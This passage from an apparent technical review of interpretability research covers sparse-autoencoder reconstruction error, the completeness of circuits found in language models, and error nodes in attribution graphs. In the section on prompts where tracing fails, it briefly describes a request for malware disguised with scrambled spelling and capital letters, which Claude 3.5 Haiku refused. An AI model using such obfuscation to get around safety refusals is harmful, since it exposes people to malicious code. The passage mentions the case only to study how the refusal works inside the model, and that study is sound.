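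Reverse engineering may still work on curved features. In Anthropic's July notes, Olah distinguishes between a feature having one dimension and behaving linearly. Features that behave linearly add together, and a stronger version of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction. A circular feature can meet this definition, because each point on the circle has its own direction and can be stronger or weaker. Olah expects most existing methods to need little change for such features, but features that do not behave linearly would be a much bigger problem. Csordás and colleagues found some of these, arranged in nested layers like an onion, in small recurrent networks trained on artificial tasks.

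### Dense activity and noise

A sparse dictionary is also badly suited to activity spread over many directions at once. An SAE with 64 active directions can rebuild a signal that uses five of them, but not one that uses 1,000 with similar strength. Such a signal could still be simple. If it always lies in the same few hundred dimensions, a linear map alongside the SAE could reconstruct it, and Engels and colleagues suggest trying this. Delisle and Tan's correction is a one-dimensional version of the same idea. Its small effect on most models suggests that one dense direction causes little of the reconstruction error in those models, but it does not rule out several hundred weaker ones.

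Pure noise would put a near-floor under reconstruction error, because almost all directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to any given vector. For a random vector in 1,000 dimensions, the best match among 1,000 random directions captures about 1% of the vector's squared length, and the best match among 16 million captures only about 3%. Gao and colleagues give noise as a possible reason for the bend in their curve, and if they are right, part of the residue contains nothing to explain.

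Nobody can yet say how much each cause contributes. What looks like noise may have a function. Anthropic's notes suggest that a network may bend a curved feature through many extra dimensions to keep nearby points apart. If a researcher keeps only the two or three largest dimensions, the rest will look like noise even though the network uses it. Better training could remove the SAE's own mistakes, and a tool with multidimensional components could handle curved features. Only structure that stays complicated however it is divided into components would support the critics' claim that no manageable set of components can explain a network.

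### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. This suggested that SAEs were systematically missing things that mattered most to the model. According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, found that the effect disappeared when they compared SAE errors with changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations, rather than in a random direction.

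The choice of comparison matters because a network's activations do not fill their space evenly. A random direction probably consists mostly of directions the network hardly uses, so moving an activation along it does little harm. The difference between two real activations lies in directions the network does use. SAE errors do about as much damage as a change along such a difference, so they are harmful but not unusually so.

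Rebuilding one layer with an ordinary SAE does moderate damage overall, raising the loss by between 0.08 and 0.24 in Delisle and Tan's tests. A rise of 0.08 lowers the model's probability for the correct next token by about 8% on (geometric) average, and a rise of 0.24 lowers it by about 21%. This average is a poor guide to any particular behaviour, because an error could ruin a few predictions and leave most untouched. Errors can also carry much of the influence inside the circuits that researchers trace.

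### Residue depends on the chosen components

Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, found a similar link between residue and behaviour without using SAEs. Yoo approximated each layer with simple maps that change each token's vector without using information from other tokens. For each vector, Yoo fitted a linear map from the values of its 64 nearest neighbours before the layer to their values after it. The residue is the part of the layer's effect that these maps don't capture.

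Yoo then put the approximated vectors back into the model and used the KL divergence to measure how much its predictions changed. Across seven small language models, larger errors tended to come with larger changes. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.32 for DistilGPT2 to 0.91 for Pythia-70M and exceeded 0.8 in five models. The pattern also appeared in Mamba models, which have no attention layers.

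The correlation is weak evidence for Yoo's conclusion that important computation is concentrated in the residue, because a larger change to a network's activations should have a larger effect on its output, whatever the change consists of. Yoo also found that, for many tokens, the residue points more than 60 degrees away from the approximated change. This is partly a result of the method, because fitting a map by least squares tends to leave errors unrelated to the fitted values. The maps also cannot bring in information from other tokens, so anything a layer does with context is likely to end up in the residue.

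Yoo stresses that the residue depends on the chosen class of maps, and that a more flexible class can capture what a simpler one misses. For the vectors that linear maps approximated worst, replacing those maps with small neural networks cut the relative error only from 0.62 to 0.57, but reduced the change in the model's predictions by about two thirds. But the small networks were harder to interpret, and they did worse than the linear maps on the easiest vectors.

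An SAE's error likewise depends on the components used for the reconstruction. Eight evenly spaced directions, used one at a time, reconstruct a circle with a residue of 5%, while a single two-dimensional component spanning the circle's plane reconstructs it exactly.

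## Why circuits found for a task are incomplete

A circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour on a task almost perfectly and still lack components that the network uses for that task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues encountered this problem in GPT-2 Small. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), they proposed three criteria for judging circuits, and later work has built on these criteria.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

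The task is to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If a sentence first mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the right next word is Mary, the indirect object. GPT-2 Small gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

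The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and its main heads work in three steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that John has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to make later heads attend less to John. Name-mover heads then copy the name they attend to most, which is usually Mary. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this limits the loss when the model is wrong.

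To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference that remains after such a replacement. $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without the set of components $K$. The criteria are:

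- faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small;
- completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of components in the circuit;
- minimality: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is a set $K$ of other components for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The circuit's average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. Every component also passed a lenient version of the minimality test, changing the logit difference by at least 1% of the original for some choice of $K$.

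Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well when the team removed random sets of heads or an entire class at once. But a search that added components to $K$ one at a time, to widen the gap between the circuit and the model, found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not interpret them.

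The circuit also does not cover the feed-forward layers, which the team left running throughout. Knocking out any one of them after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of those together left the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore depends partly on layers that nobody had explained.

Even so, the explanation predicted a new kind of mistake. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that occurs only once, a second mention of Mary should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. Adding one raised the share of sentences in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability from 0.7% to 23%. When another mention of John was added instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

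### Backups

Suppose that either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce a logit difference of 4, that having both adds nothing, and that the logit difference is 0 without them. Ablating one at a time would suggest that neither matters. A circuit containing only A is faithful, but it fails the completeness test when $K$ is A, because removing A reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0 while the model, which still has B, stays at 4. A circuit containing both components passes the completeness test for every choice of $K$. It also passes the minimality test, because removing B has no effect while A is present but lowers the logit difference by 4 once A is gone.

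GPT-2 Small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began supplying the name. They added the eight most influential of these to the circuit. Before the knockout, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others attended to both names equally or to John.

A smaller circuit, which left out the backup heads and the two heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the final circuit did. Judged by faithfulness alone, it would have seemed the better explanation, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

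None of this makes the behaviour irreducible. The backups were components missing from the circuit, and "A or B" describes their interaction completely. The large gaps the search found are more troubling, because nobody has shown that adding a few more backups would close them.

### Self-repair in a larger model

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

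The team gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer's contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer changed. When they did this to middle layers, the changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. For example, if a middle layer contributed 2 to the logit, replacing its output would lower the final logit by only about 0.6.

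Two mechanisms produced this result. In one, a later attention layer increased its contribution, as a backup would. In the other, late feed-forward layers that normally lower the preferred answer's logit lowered it less. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit and a feed-forward layer then removes half of that, leaving 1.5. Ablating the attention layer leaves 0, a drop of 1.5 rather than 3, although no other layer has replaced its contribution. The balance between the two mechanisms shifted with depth. When the team ablated attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the feed-forward layers.

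Ablating a component changes the calculation that the ablation is supposed to measure, which is a problem for anyone who ranks components by how much damage their removal does. But the later layers' responses were roughly proportional to the ablated layer's contribution, and in the examples McGrath and colleagues examined, most later attention layers hardly changed. This counts against the critics' first premise, that behaviour depends on very many weak interactions, at least for simple factual recall and for components as large as whole layers. McGrath and colleagues did not look at individual heads or directions, where the interactions could be more complicated.

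### Telling AND, OR and addition apart

Testing every combination of components would reveal all the backups, but it would take far too long. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a faster method that tests each connection in two ways. Noising runs the model on a normal prompt and pastes in an activation from a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different name. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and pastes in an activation from the normal one.

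| How two inputs combine | Corrupt one in a normal run | Restore one in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND (both necessary) | Effect disappears | No change |
| OR (either sufficient) | No change | Effect returns |
| Addition | Part of the effect disappears | Part of the effect returns |

Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they miss some or all of the connections in an OR gate. Chen and colleagues build one circuit by noising and another by denoising, with the same number of connections in each. They classify connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive.

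They checked this classification on the two-names task in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two connections from each group. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. OR connections nearly always came from heads with the same function in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions.

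The combined method also gave more consistent results. Methods that use only noising keep one branch of an OR more or less at random, so repeated searches return different circuits. With one search method and circuits of 1,000 connections, combining the two techniques reduced the average disagreement between repeated searches by about 90 connections. Removing the combined circuits also hurt the model's performance more than removing ordinary ones, as expected if they contain more of the backups. The combined circuits were no more faithful than ordinary circuits, because a circuit needs only one branch of each OR to be faithful.

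The method would still miss some interactions, even ones that are easy to state once someone has found them. Suppose the two inputs of an exclusive-or are both 1 in the normal run and both 0 in the corrupted run. Changing either input alone changes the output from 0 to 1 in both runs, so the method would call the pair additive, although changing both inputs has no effect.

### Scores that depend on the test

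How faithful a circuit seems depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the two-names circuit, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the circuit's score |
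|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Paste in activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Use more sentences to calculate the average activation | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

The last change is only in the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. The circuit's total is 4.5, which is 90% of the model's total of 5. But its scores on the individual sentences are 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%.

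Part of the disagreement arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew how it worked. The program computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary when its activations are replaced with those from another input, which leaves this information intact, but essential when they are set to zero, which destroys it. Earlier researchers had used one kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and the other to search for it, so their search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

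For the two-names task, researchers have to decide whether a circuit should explain why the model outputs a name at all, or only why it outputs one name rather than the other. Once they have decided, much of the apparent instability is a problem with the metric rather than with the idea of explaining networks by their parts.

The variation between individual sentences is harder to dismiss. Even with a fixed procedure, the circuit's logit difference exceeded the model's on some sentences and fell far short of it on others, so a good average partly reflects errors that cancel out. Some scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero (a difference of 2 in the circuit and 0.01 in the model gives 20,000%). But the middle half of the scores also covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so on many ordinary sentences the circuit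 is missing something or includes something that other components normally counteract.

### The worst inputs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three published circuits do worst. One was the two-names circuit. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 Small, completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1517 to 15" with a later year. The third circuit, in a small transformer with only attention layers, names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. For each task the researchers combined 1,000 normal prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's.

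| Circuit | Average KL divergence | Worst of a million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two names | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The greater-than circuit held up best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. The simple explanation for these cases is that they combined a late year such as 94, which leaves few possible answers, with a corrupted prompt ending in 01, which allows almost any answer.

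Many of the two-names circuit's worst failures involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active in romantic ones. The dataset has only eight objects, so romantic ones are not unusual inputs. The same corrupted prompt caused seven of the Python circuit's ten worst cases. It contained a parameter called "file", which the circuit predicted even though the normal prompt didn't mention it.

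These figures are not comparable with the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported. The logit difference compares two names, but the KL divergence covers every possible next token. The corrupted sentences also differed from the normal ones in objects and places, whereas the original pairs differed only in names. Some of the error may therefore come from information the circuit was never meant to carry.

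The failures that follow a pattern suggest missing components, which researchers could look for and add. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also found failures that seemed random, and they do not know whether those can be fixed. These failures are better evidence for the critics, though closer study might reveal a pattern in them too.

### Stricter statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned the criteria for a good circuit into formal tests. One checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. Another removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance is statistically independent of the full model's. The last checks whether removing any connection from the circuit has no more effect than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

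| Circuit | Equal performance | Nothing left outside | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled programs show that a network can pass all three tests, but people designed those networks to have clean circuits. Among the trained models, only two circuits passed any test, and both were small circuits from toy transformers.

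The first test is stricter than it sounds because it measures how often the circuit outperforms the model, but not by how much. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.55 on every sentence would fail if the model's were always 3.56. Failing the second test is stronger evidence of missing components because it means the rest of the network still carries information relevant to the task.

The third test found that about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the two-names circuit's, could each be removed without any loss of faithfulness. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head matters, because they could remove other heads first, while this test removes one connection from an otherwise intact circuit. A backup can therefore count as necessary in their test but unnecessary in this one. Some of the "unnecessary" connections may be ones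 that make the circuit more complete.

The greater-than and two-names circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the language model Chinchilla turns its chosen answer to a multiple-choice question into the letter A, B, C or D. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study as a warning. The model has 5,120 attention heads and 80 feed-forward layers. Of these, 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) supplied 80% of the direct positive contributions to the correct letter. Pasting in those 45 components' activations from a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on that question.

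Some attention heads attend to the correct answer's letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions were enough to describe how these heads pick out the right letter, with no loss of performance. They guessed that the three dimensions represented an item's place in a list, so that the heads selected an answer by its position, such as second, rather than by its letter, such as "B". If so, the same description should work with other labels.

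It worked just as well when the team changed the punctuation between the answers or removed the introductory sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, it recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Replacing the letters with numbers was not a clear test, because Chinchilla itself did badly with numbers.

The failure was mainly in the description of the heads. The three dimensions came from questions with answers labelled A to D, and they seem to combine a general feature for position in a list with something specific to those four letters. A description that includes both features might work for other labels. The result shows that people can find the right components and still misunderstand what they do, but not that countless other components were involved. The study also covered only the last steps and did not explain how Chinchilla determines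 which answer is correct.

### Circuits that different tasks share

If circuits are separate modules, removing the circuit for one task should leave other tasks mostly unharmed. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, the two-names task and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components that most influenced the answer, then defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as the components, and once with individual feed-forward neurons.

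| | Heads and whole layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components in a model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

These figures come from one method of estimating influence. A second method gave the same contrast, with 78.4% against 4.5% in the middle row and 5.4 points against 26.8 in the last row. But the two methods selected quite different components, and their circuits for the same task overlapped less than the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

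Circuits made of heads and whole layers overlapped heavily, even for unrelated tasks. Two tasks' circuits shared on average 56% of their combined components with the first method, and somewhat less with the second. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons, so removing a whole layer is likely to harm performance on almost any task. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the tasks' mechanisms are inseparable, and better evidence that whole layers are too large a unit.

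Neurons were much more specific to a task, except in the two-names task, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. But few neurons recurred from one example to the next. The calculation could still be orderly. Suppose each prompt mentions one of 20 cities and the model has separate neurons for each city. Each of these neurons would appear in 5% of the examples, so the task's circuit would contain none of them, even though each example has a simple explanation. In a preliminary test on one model, features from sparse autoencoders gave results much like those for neurons. Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit might be better defined as a set of components that varies with the input. That definition could include the city neurons, but a complete explanation would then also have to state which inputs use which components.

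## Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a circuit for a single prompt. It shows which components were active and how much each one contributed to the others and to the next token. The components can differ completely from one prompt to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced Anthropic's version of the method, which adds error nodes to the graph to represent the part of the model's activations that the components fail to reconstruct. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

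### Replacing the feed-forward layers

The first step is to train a substitute for the network's feed-forward layers. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE only rebuilds activations. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features' activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted feed-forward output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

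$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets numbers below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared error over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. Networks often amplify the same information over successive layers, and a single cross-layer feature can represent the whole chain.

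The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every feed-forward layer, while the attention layers run as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts by keeping only those on which the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 59% for GPT-2 Small. The test is demanding because an error in one layer alters the input to the next, so errors accumulate.

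### How the error node makes the graph add up

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which corrects these errors. They run the original model on the prompt and record the error at every feed-forward layer and token. They then add each error back as a constant:

$$y^\ell = \hat{y}^\ell + e^\ell$$

They also freeze the attention patterns, which specify how much each token attends to each earlier one, and the divisors that the network uses for normalisation. The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, this holds only for the given prompt, because the errors differ between inputs.

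With attention and normalisation frozen, each feature's input (before its threshold) is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, active features and error nodes. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that is fixed for the prompt. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so their contributions cannot be traced further back.

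Suppose a feed-forward layer outputs (3.8, 3.4, 2) and the transcoder predicts (3, 4, 2). The error node holds the difference, (0.8, −0.6, 0). A later feature that reads only the first number receives 3.8, of which 3 comes from known features and 0.8 from the error node. If the transcoder had predicted only zeros, the error node would have supplied the entire 3.8, and the graph's total would still have matched the model's value exactly. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the graph explains anything.

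Researchers also cannot simply discard the errors. Marks and colleagues had earlier traced circuits made of SAE features. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that removing the residual-stream error nodes from such a circuit severely disrupts the model.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1. Let $\hat{A}_{v,u}$ be the resulting share of node $v$'s input that comes directly from node $u$. Multiplying the shares along each path and adding up all the paths gives the total influence of one node on another:

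$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Every path traced back from the predicted token $t$ ends either at one of the prompt's tokens, $E$, or at an error node, $R$. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from the prompt's tokens:

$$\text{Replacement} = \frac{\sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}}{\sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e} + \sum_{r \in R} B_{t,r}}$$

The completeness score looks only one step back. For each node with inputs, it takes the share of direct input that does not come from error nodes. It then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence $c_v$ on the predicted token:

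$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v c_v \left(1 - \sum_{r \in R} \hat{A}_{v,r}\right)}{\sum_v c_v}$$

If a graph is a chain of five steps and each step gets 10% of its input from an error node, its completeness is 0.9 but its replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Two groups outside Anthropic have since published scores for open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) tests a new training method.

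| Source | Model | Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, one prompt | Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Same model and prompt | One per layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, average of 100 prompts | Cross-layer | 0.617 | 0.902 |

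Cross-layer transcoders improve the replacement score much more than completeness, probably because they shorten paths through the graph. On one prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Comparisons between models are less reliable, since the scores also depend on the prompts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), for example, reports that both scores rose as conversations got longer, for unknown reasons.

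Neither score measures understanding, because both count a path through a feature as explained even if nobody can describe the feature. A graph that treated every original neuron as a feature would score 1 on both. A higher score also does not necessarily mean a better imitation of the original model. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by researchers from five organisations, describes fine-tuning GPT-2 transcoders to match the original model's predictions. This brought the predictions closer, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) accordingly treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, and judges a replacement model by how closely its predictions match the original's.

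### From Dallas to Austin

Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes that supply about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. In one example, pruning left 55 nodes, and completeness was 0.70 when the removed nodes were counted as errors. Keeping 236 nodes raised completeness to 0.87. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

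Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

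The team tested this in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The changed answer is the strongest evidence here, because the procedure nearly guarantees some of the direct effects of one feature on another.

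Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the swap on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Ameisen and colleagues also often needed such large changes, and suspect that the features they manipulate capture only part of each mechanism.

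The graph therefore identifies the intermediate step but leaves other parts of the calculation unexplained. In Gemma, the Texas features that Hanna and colleagues changed were at the word "Dallas", but the model predicts the answer at the end of the prompt, so attention heads had to carry the information there. The graph includes what they carried but does not explain why they attended to "Dallas". Error nodes also add input at each layer and token, and the graph cannot show what that input represents or where it came from.

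### Prompts on which the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. They published only successful cases, and they think that even in those they found just a small fraction of the mechanisms.

Freezing attention causes some of the clearest failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, offering (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because a feature for text following "(b)" is active. It does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because this identification affected the answer by directing attention. Further investigation found three features that mark correct answers, and experiments showed that they were crucial. No error node records this omission, because freezing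 the attention patterns reproduces them perfectly.

When someone used scrambled spelling and capital letters to ask Haiku for malware, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had activated the refusal features. This supports the critics' third premise, that the residue matters most in unusual cases. It is weaker evidence that the residue is irreducible, because the transcoder was trained on more typical text. The joint report also found that error nodes often prevented researchers from tracing important circuits in smaller open models.

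A graph can also omit a cause because it includes only active features. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents an answer about someone, it may be because the "can't answer" features were inactive when they should have been active. Researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method requires them to suspect the cause in advance.

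Complexity remains a problem even when the relevant features are active and the errors are small. Pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Features can also be narrower than the concepts people would use. In one set of 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on every prompt. Grouping features by hand gets around this but takes a lot of work and probably loses information. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes automating the grouping, which would save labour but not simplify the underlying graph.

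### Bringing attention into the graph

An attention head decides how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ by calculating a score from both of their vectors. Leaving out normalisation and position, the score is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W x_j$$

where $W$ is a matrix belonging to the head. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each token. Researchers can therefore explain attention by finding the pairs that contribute most. But with 100 active features per token there are 10,000 pairs for each head and each pair of tokens, and any error in either vector adds terms that nobody can interpret.

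In 2025, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs to extend attribution graphs to attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the features that make one token attend to another, but does not use SAEs.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a different approach, in which further training made GPT-2's attention sparser. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer attention heads. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", it took five heads instead of more than 40. Much of the complexity of GPT-2's attention was therefore avoidable, though the simpler graphs describe the modified model and not the original.

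### Reducing the error

Zhuo and colleagues found that the error varies greatly between layers. With 10 active features in each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, the fraction of variance unexplained was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Their method keeps the total at 360 active features but lets the transcoder learn how to distribute them across layers. This raised the average replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617, although the average unexplained variance fell only from 27.6% to 27.1%.

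Enlarging the dictionary reduces the unexplained variance only slowly. That variance was proportional to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer, so doubling the dictionary reduced it by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving it would take about 76 times as many features. This result covers only one kind of transcoder, with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer. Within those limits, it supports the critics' fourth premise, much as the slow improvement of SAEs does.

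Errors also vary with the kind of data. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to image generators. In one generator, the transcoders' normalised error was 4% to 23% in the part of the network that processes the image, but at most 2.9% in the part that processes text.

### When the replacement works differently

A transcoder could reproduce all of a model's activations on ordinary text and still compute them differently from the original model. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in both the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared difference was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Effects between individual features were easier to predict. On 20 prompts, the influence of one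 feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first in the original model.

The cross-layer design contributes to the problem. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders for individual layers showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforcing one another. The cross-layer version replaced a chain of seven Copenhagen steps with features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid the reinforcement. In Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder, the last layer has on average only 0.9 active features of its own, and features from earlier layers produce part of its output. A graph can therefore have a better replacement score while putting some of the computation in the wrong place.

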